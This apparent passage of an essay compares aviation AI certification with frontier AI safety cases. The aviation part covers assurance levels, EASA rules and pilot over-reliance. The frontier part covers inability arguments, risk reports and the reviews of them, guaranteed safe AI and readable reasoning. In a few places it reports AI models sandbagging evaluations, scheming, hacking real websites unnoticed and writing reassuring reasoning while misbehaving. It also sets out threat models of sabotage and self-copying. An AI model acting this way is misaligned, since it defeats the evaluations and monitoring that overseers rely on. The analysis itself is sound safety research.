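The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026. At the end of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including worked examples, are due in mid-2027.

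The first edition will also be narrow. The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and developers can't use it if the hazard analysis calls for anything stricter than Level C. The committee had not agreed on even initial guidance for Levels A and B. A second edition is meant to add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

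EASA's first proposed rules (NPA 2025-07) are not final either. They respond to the EU's AI Act and set general standards for AI that assists people or cooperates with them. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses or its second proposal.

In June 2026, EASA proposed widening its guidance. Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA did not mention any change to the exclusion of Levels A and B in its announcement. That exclusion will be hard to reconcile with advanced automation, because a failure tends to be more severe when nobody is there to correct it. The runway-sign detector rose from Level D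 to Level B or A for this reason.

Approved products are harder to find than guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 summary of its work on AI mentions none. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics in July 2026, also mentions none and describes safety-critical uses as still in the future. The Collins issue paper is the clearest public sign that a regulator has agreed on how to approve an airborne network.

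### What experience at low levels can teach

The best argument for the compromise is that it lets regulators and developers make their early mistakes where mistakes do little harm. The cruise-level adviser is a good place to start because a conventional algorithm can do the same job. Engineers can rerun each flight on a ground computer and count how often the network's advice was worse than the algorithm's. Without that comparison, a recommendation that wasted a little fuel would probably go unnoticed, and the airline would learn little from the flying hours.

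But experience with one network is weak evidence about another. If the adviser ran for a million hours without a serious error, that would be strong evidence about the adviser but almost none about a network that finds runways, because the two would differ in data and task, and perhaps in design.

Level D projects also leave out the hardest part, because Level D doesn't require developers to look for unintended functions. Regulators could approve many of these projects without anyone testing a replacement for structural coverage. They would get better at judging datasets and test results, which is useful, but they would have no more reason than before to trust a network at Level A.

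Developers could learn more from these projects by using stricter methods than the level requires. Collins did something similar in a research project with EASA, applying mathematical verification to a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts. The team checked the network's stability, robustness and whether its output moved in the right direction as its inputs changed. Developers could also predict a network's failure rate before it enters service and publish the observed rate afterwards. A series of accurate predictions would be evidence that the methods work, and that evidence could carry over to more critical systems.

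Regulators may learn more from small drones than from advisory systems in airliners. A network that flies a drone does the job regulators worry about most, and investigators can study its crashes, which usually kill no one.

### Advice that pilots come to rely on

The flight-bag version of the sign detector is Level D only because the pilot still looks for signs. Suppose a pilot working alone misses one sign in 10,000, the network misses one in 1,000, and their misses are independent (all invented assumptions). If the pilot keeps looking as carefully as before, both will miss the same sign only once in 10 million signs. If the pilot stops looking and just listens for the network's alerts, one sign in 1,000 will go unnoticed, ten times worse than having no network.

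The benefit disappears long before pilots stop looking altogether. If they relied entirely on the network for one sign in ten, they would miss about one sign in 10,000, the same as without the network. Pilots have good reason to rely on a network that is nearly always right, so its failures may become more dangerous as it improves.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants assurance effort to match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. This is a better rule than one based on the pilot's official role, but reliance is hard to predict. Regulators could ask for simulator trials in which the system sometimes gives bad advice, and repeat them after crews have used it for a year. If most crews followed the bad advice, the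 system would need a higher assurance level than it started with.

Reliance matters less for cruise levels, where poor advice would usually waste fuel. It matters more for some products now in development. Ryan describes a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare their options and identify uncertainties. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker. That may be formally true even if tired pilots in an emergency nearly always choose the first option on the screen.

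### Complexity as well as severity

Severity determines how much confidence engineers need in a system. Cofer adds a second scale, complexity, to judge how much confidence they can get. He thinks developers could assure networks up to Level A if the inputs are a few well-defined numbers with known limits. They would have to follow the full learning-assurance process and justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour, using proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. He doesn't think complex networks, such as those that interpret images, can meet these demands yet.

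| | Failure would be minor | Failure could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| A few numbers as input | Cruise-level advice: test it as a black box | Collision avoidance: check every case or prove the properties |
| Camera images as input | Reading signs to a pilot: test it, and watch how much pilots rely on it | Taxiing or landing without a pilot: no accepted method |

EASA's initial exclusion treats both boxes on the right alike. It would exclude a collision-avoidance network at Level A or B even if engineers had compared its advice with the original table at every grid point and corrected every difference. Excluding the complex networks is sensible, because nobody knows how to show that they are safe enough. A regulator could reasonably judge the simple ones case by case, on the evidence for each.

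Relaxing the exclusion in this way would bring limited benefit, because aircraft need simple networks least. Cofer notes that these networks mostly save memory or computing time on jobs that conventional software can already do. The demand is for networks that handle perception. According to Evans, the air-taxi company Joby Aviation uses machine learning in its autonomous flight software only to navigate without GPS, detect obstacles and recognise terrain.

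## Frontier models: safety cases without a specification

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have no fixed task, unlike an obstacle detector, which has one task even if nobody can specify it completely. The same model might help one person translate a contract and another repair a water company's control software, and its developer learns about most of these uses only after release.

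*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the safety engineering of a critical system into eight steps. Learned systems cause trouble at steps 6 and 7, because engineers don't know in detail how they work. General-purpose models also cause trouble at steps 1 to 5, because nobody knows where people will use them.

| Step | For an autopilot | For a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
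| 1. Describe the environment | The airframe, the weather, the sensors and how they fail | Anyone with a keyboard, and any software that customers connect |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the selected altitude | Help with whatever people ask |
| 3. Look for hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | Different for every use |
| 4. Set safety requirements | Nobody expects the failure in the lifetime of all aircraft of the type | The model must not help people make biological weapons, for example |
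| 5. Check that the requirements deal with the hazards | Specialists review them and repeat the review as the design changes | Nobody can list the hazards of unknown uses |
| 6. Specify how the system works | A detailed design | A training procedure and a very large set of weights |
| 7. Verify the system | Reviews, analysis and tests | Mostly tests |
| 8. Write the assurance case | It draws on all the steps above | It has to manage without most of them |

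In conventional software, engineers decide what a program should do and then write it. Frontier developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next token, and then test it to find out what it can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's capabilities can change later with a new prompt, further training or extra tools. For example, a model that can't break into a computer by itself might succeed once somebody lets it run commands and read the results. A supplier may also update its model without notice, so a company that has built a product on that model can't rely on its earlier tests.

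### What is left of the assurance principles

Developers can still follow some ordinary practices unchanged, such as recording exactly which version of a model they tested and where its parts came from. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a minimum for trusting any system. But the main principles apply only in weaker forms.

| Principle | Form it takes for a frontier model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
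| Determinism | Engineers can make one version give repeatable answers | A slightly different wording may still get a very different answer |
| Traceable requirements | Links from each feared harm to the tests that look for it | Links from the tests to parts of the model |
| Thorough verification | Tests of dangerous abilities, and attempts by experts to make the model misbehave | A measure of how much of the model's behaviour the tests reached |
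| Assurance levels | Thresholds of ability that call for stronger safeguards | An industry standard for setting the thresholds |

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the comparison in the last row, between the safety levels that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set for themselves and the integrity levels of older industries. They would like standards bodies to develop something similar for frontier models.

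The requirements also tend to concern what a model must not do. An engineer can show that the altitude alert sounds at 200 feet by testing it at that height, but evaluators who want to show that a model can't help anyone attack a power station have to argue from their own failed attempts to get such help.

### How the safety case reached frontier AI

A safety case doesn't require any particular kind of evidence, which makes it attractive to developers who have no specification to test against. British nuclear engineers formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed it for advanced AI, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended it both for developers' own decisions and for regulators. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, made safety cases a research topic the same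 year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety policies.

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four arguments that a developer might use:

- Inability: the model can't cause the harm, even without safeguards.
- Control: the model can't cause the harm because safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but will reliably choose not to.
- Deference: the developer relies on the judgement of an AI adviser that it has good reason to believe.

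Inability is the simplest argument, and developers in 2024 mostly relied on it, explicitly or not. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) at the UK institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks.

### An inability argument from top to bottom

The template starts with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until evaluators can check each against evidence.

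1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it. A full safety case would have similar branches for other dangers, such as biological weapons.
2. Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, and the model poses no unacceptable risk of either kind.
3. For conventional attacks, experts have identified the scenarios that matter. Each scenario has an attacker, a method and a target. In one of them, a technical person without security training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
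4. Two sets of exercises can stand in for this scenario, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them. In each exercise, the model has to retrieve a piece of text hidden in a computer system.
5. The exercises resemble real attacks closely enough, and the pass mark is right. Evaluators support this with expert opinion and with experiments on how well untrained people and apprentices do without the model.
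6. The evaluators have chosen suitable ways to run the exercises. The model might work alone, work with occasional hints, or assist a person.
7. The model's results stay below the apprentice's level each time.
8. The low results reflect a lack of ability. The evaluators tried hard enough to get the best out of the model, and the model didn't deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

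Suppose untrained people solve 10% of the exercises using only an internet search and apprentices solve 40% (both figures are invented). If untrained people with the model solve 22%, the claim about them holds. But an attacker might connect the model to better tools, so evaluators have to test that too. If the model then solves 45%, the claim fails, even though the model's weights are the same.

Goemans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep improving the prompts and tools until further effort brings little gain. They also recommend training the model further on examples of solved exercises. A model that is hiding its ability should be less able to resist this training than a change of prompt. Other experts should then review the records of individual attempts.

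The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. Because the company wants to release the model, evaluators may choose exercises that it does badly on. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the list of scenarios may be incomplete. A hostile state may have better training examples than the evaluators.

### Where the argument is weakest

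The claim about novel attacks in the second step has the least support. Nobody can write exercises for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template's evidence is that the developer monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the model offline in an emergency. These measures would limit the damage, but they don't show that the model can't carry out such attacks. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might come faster than anyone could respond and that a company would be reluctant to withdraw its product. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model.

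Feakins and colleagues object to the same step because it attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no argument to connect them. The omission hides a problem with the reasoning. Anyone who wrote out the missing argument would have to claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks because somebody will notice them in time.

The step from low scores to inability has more support, and how much depends on how often evaluators fail to bring out an ability the model has. Assume that a model without the ability always scores below the pass mark. If a model with the ability also scores below it one time in five because of such failures, a low score has a weight of 0.67 on the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure. If this happens four times in five, the weight is only 0.11.

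```
careful evaluators:   (1 - 0.2) / (1 + 0.2) = 0.67
careless evaluators:  (1 - 0.8) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.11
```

So the evaluators' effort matters as much as the score. They could estimate how often they miss an ability by testing models in which other researchers have deliberately hidden one.

Goemans and colleagues also let developers concentrate on the easiest attacks, on the grounds that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This inference is less safe for AI models than for people, who usually learn easy things first. A model can be excellent at something most people find hard and poor at something most people find easy.

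Finally, doubts about individual claims add up. If the argument needs eight claims and experts are 95% confident in each, their confidence that all eight are true is about 66% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 60%. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, but suggest that later versions should assign probabilities. They also assume that they have found every important reason a test might understate a model's ability, and describe such uncertainty about completeness as "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier safety cases.

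### What happens when models pass the tests

An inability argument works only while the model lacks the dangerous capability in question. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models that month, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the models had become too capable for the standard tests, so the claim that they could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had given the same answer and Anthropic had picked them at random, about one in six of their colleagues could plausibly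 have disagreed.

In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported this. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

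Because Anthropic had set out its reasons, METR could accept a conclusion without accepting the evidence offered for it. A bare statement that the model was safe would have given the reviewers much less to assess.

### What companies publish in 2026

Most developers release a new model with a system card that reports test results and safeguards. Anthropic also writes reports on overall risk. In the first, a pilot, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance about harms that would require the model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, but less about harms it could cause with a single action.

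Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover the dangers considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy also recommends that frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety once models reach certain abilities. It doesn't define how strong the argument must be, because Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify the tests and safeguards in detail.

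The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Its section on misalignment, in which models act against their developers' intentions, comes closest to a safety case. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It then defends numbered claims about how likely each type of misalignment is and how much of the harm the company would prevent. Together, the claims imply a "very low" risk, which Anthropic raised to "low" because of its uncertainty.

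Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary by a writer on AI, welcomes the report's openness but disputes several claims. Two of his objections would be familiar to safety engineers:

- Much of the argument depends on the first claim, that models can't do much harm covertly. Anthropic itself acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail without it.
- The company prepared for the eight dangers it had listed, so dealing with them is weak evidence that it could deal with one it hadn't listed. Mowshowitz compares this to testing a model on data that it has already seen.

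He also questions whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. In one set of tests, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Developers can also argue that a new model is safe by comparing it with an older one. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model's abilities did not go beyond those of the company's most capable model. This approach saves work and is sensible when the two models are alike. But the case for the new model is no better than the case for the old one, and an average test score could hide a dangerous task that the new model does better.

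### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. It generally expects developers to use the best available methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. They have to identify risks, estimate how likely and severe they are, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that this process goes far beyond what companies were doing.

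Before a model goes on the market, its developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The law firm BCLP notes that developers must also report serious incidents, and must do so within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, has similar requirements. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the companies' own policies were a foundation for both laws and the European rules. A developer can largely comply with the state laws by following a framework it wrote itself.

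None of this yet meets the standard of a safety case in an older industry.

| | Older industries | Anthropic's Risk Reports | The EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an explicit argument? | Yes | Yes | The developer has to justify accepting the risk |
| How low must the risk be? | Often a number, agreed with a regulator | Words such as "low" | The developer sets its own criteria |
| Who decides? | Often a regulator, before the system enters service | The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer | The developer, after sending its report to the AI Office |

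Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only in some circumstances, such as when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. An independent trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

If the risk from the whole industry is high, the policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but a safety case has to show that the system itself is acceptably safe, and an aircraft maker can't get an unsafe airliner approved because its competitors' airliners are also unsafe.

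### The criticism from safety engineers

Bloomfield and Rushby mainly object that the evidence is far too weak for the stakes. They think random testing and attempts to provoke bad behaviour give very low confidence, and they say engineers can't reach the confidence a critical system needs just by running more of these tests. Yet they found that most company and government frameworks relied on such tests, and on training the model further when a test went badly. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse. Their 2025 position paper says that a threat to humanity's existence would require massive assurance even if its probability were low.

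Bloomfield and Rushby also object to assessing a model apart from its use. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own, because whether software is safe depends on what it controls. A chatbot that invents a fact one time in a hundred may be acceptable for suggesting recipes but dangerous for calculating drug doses. The EU code starts from the approach they criticise, because it explicitly applies to models and not to AI systems.

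A third complaint is that the frameworks' hazard analysis concentrates on a few catastrophes, and Bloomfield and Rushby couldn't find out how these were chosen. They suggest that developers also study representative everyday uses, since a small harm can become intolerable when millions of people experience it. They recommend borrowing the design basis event from nuclear engineering, where engineers choose the largest earthquake or flood that a plant must withstand, justify the choice, and consider separately how people would recover from something worse.

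Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues doubt that a fault in a model's goals counts as a hazard only when it could cause harm on that scale. The same fault might lead a chatbot to flatter a vulnerable user and lead a powerful agent to sabotage a laboratory, so engineers could learn something about the larger harm by studying the smaller one.

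Their other main objection is that frontier safety cases begin too late, since most cover only the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engineers argue that an engine is safe based on the decisions they made throughout its design. Firing birds at the engine to see whether it survives provides only one piece of evidence among many. Feakins and colleagues add that frontier researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the success of safety cases in older industries. If the researchers leave out the methods behind that success, they lose the justification.

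Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier system won't have a catastrophic impact. It considers two dangers, weapons of mass destruction and a model that deceives its developers, and asks what the developer did about each during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, the developer might:

1. Establish that the ability comes partly from the training data, and that nobody can remove every relevant document from so much text.
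2. Train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests.
3. Teach it to reason about the safety rules before it answers, because the first round of training is imperfect.
4. Record the remaining risk and name a person who accepts it. That includes new risks from the safeguards, such as a model that learned from human feedback to flatter people.

This is better organised than a list of test results, and it would show a reviewer which decisions the developer had skipped, but it doesn't make the evidence much stronger. For deception, Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A safety engineer would ask how often a model that schemes in 1% of tests would scheme in real use, and nobody knows how to calculate that from the test results.

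### How frontier researchers reply

Goemans and colleagues concede much of this, saying that a complete safety case for a frontier model isn't feasible yet and that their template doesn't guarantee safety. They defend it on the grounds that developers already rely on these arguments when they release models, and that writing them down shows where people disagree. *Safety cases for frontier AI* makes a similar point and adds that a flexible method will remain useful as the technology changes. METR's review supports this defence.

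They also chose not to state a numerical limit on risk. Nobody can currently calculate such a number reliably, so they think a verbal threshold is more honest. That is fair, but a developer can then call a risk "low" and nobody can show that the label is wrong.

Lee and colleagues respond to the criticism that frontier safety cases depart from established methods. They argue that those methods assume a stable system with a known specification. Safety cases for AI therefore need other kinds of reasoning, they say, such as comparison with an existing system, and must change whenever the model does. Their example is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Comparison works well there because officials already do the job, and their decisions provide a baseline. For risks such as weapons or sabotage, there is no acceptable baseline.

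Each side of the debate over models and systems is right about different harms. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes knows its environment and can carry out all the early steps, so it would be foolish to rely on the developer's general tests instead. But some dangers come from what a model can do anywhere. A chatbot that works as designed might still give useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and no hospital's safety case will cover that. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recognise that harm can come from a system's capabilities as well as its failures. The developer's safety case should therefore cover abilities that are dangerous in any setting, and the product builder's the hazards of that product.

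Bloomfield and Rushby's preferred remedy, a simple guard outside the model, is also hard to apply here. A guard against weapons advice has to tell a dangerous chemistry question from a harmless one, which requires understanding language. Anthropic uses classifiers for this, which are themselves learned programs. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such checking will probably need more AI. A guard can be simpler where the model takes actions. For instance, it can refuse any payment above a fixed sum.

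Some frontier researchers are more sceptical of safety cases than safety engineers are. Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that asking a company to argue for safety harms its reasoning, and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. But safety engineers share Greenblatt's worry, and call a case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety". A developer could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to write a case that the model is dangerous, and publishing both.

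Bloomfield and Rushby also argued in 2025 that existential threats were remote and that regulators should prioritize AI only a little more capable than the systems then available. That advice looks weaker after a year in which models hacked real websites without their developer noticing. These incidents don't justify neglecting everyday harms, but Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is no longer a good reason to treat extreme harms as distant.

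### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to replace test-based arguments with proof. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues introduced "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI's actions satisfy the specification in the world model, and ideally puts a numerical limit on the chance of harm. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a programme based on this idea.

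The three parts are easy to imagine for an aircraft on a taxiway. The world model contains the equations for steering and braking, the specification requires the wheels to stay on the pavement, and the verifier proves that the controller meets this requirement. The collision-avoidance networks also had all three parts. For a general-purpose assistant, the world model would have to predict what people do with the assistant's answers, and the specification would have to define harm in terms a computer could check.

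Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal speculative. They had earlier praised it as an exception to the weak methods in other frameworks, but pointed out that it covers only three of their eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, checking that the requirements are the right ones, or the overall assurance case. They think engineers most often go wrong in those steps.

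Verification has become much more practical because AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs about real software. The other two parts, the world model and the specification, remain speculative for anything that involves human behaviour.

A guarantee is also only as reliable as its world model. For example, a proof might limit the chance of a disaster to one in a million, while experts think there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important and a 10% chance of disaster if it does (all figures are invented).

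```
chance of disaster = at most 1/1,000,000 + 1/100 * 1/10 = about 1 in 1,000
```

A proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change the total. Researchers would gain far more by improving the world model, and for that they would need the same knowledge of the environment as for the first of the eight steps.

The approach is most promising where a general-purpose model produces something narrower than itself. For example, a model could design a controller for a power grid, and engineers could require a proof about the controller before installing it, without needing to trust or understand the model. The approach would leave out most of what people use frontier models for, since nobody can write a specification for good legal advice or a kind reply.

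### Keeping the reasoning readable

A milder restriction would mostly preserve a model's abilities but rule out designs whose reasoning people can't read. Many frontier models write out their reasoning in words before they answer or act. Developers could instead let a model represent its intermediate steps as long lists of numbers, which might work better but would mean nothing to a reader.

Feakins and colleagues use this as an example of a hazard that managers should consider before they build anything. Safety engineers try to remove a hazard from the design before they add protection against it. A developer that waited until release to consider the hazard would already have paid for training, and would be much less willing to give up the design.

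Readable reasoning restores a little of what traceability provides. If an agent deletes a file, an engineer can look for the reason in the text, much as they could look up which requirement a line of code serves. It also takes far less compute than sparse language models that people can read weight by weight. But the text is part of the model's output, not a record of its calculations. A model may leave out its real reason, or solve an easy problem without writing down any reasoning.

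Developers can also make a model's written reasoning unreliable by accident. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write reassuring reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report disclosed a good deal of training that exposed the reasoning to this kind of pressure. The same report uses readable reasoning as evidence that models can't do much in secret. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

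So a rule against unreadable designs would be necessary but not sufficient for this kind of evidence. It would also be difficult for one company to keep, because a competitor that didn't follow it might produce a better model. An industry-wide rule would avoid that problem if someone could check compliance.

Developers could meanwhile measure what the restriction achieves with a blind test like the one for defective networks. Reviewers would see only the written reasoning and try to identify the models trained to misbehave. If reviewers caught fewer of those models from one generation to the next, the developer would have to rely less on the reasoning in its safety case, even if it was still entirely in plain English.
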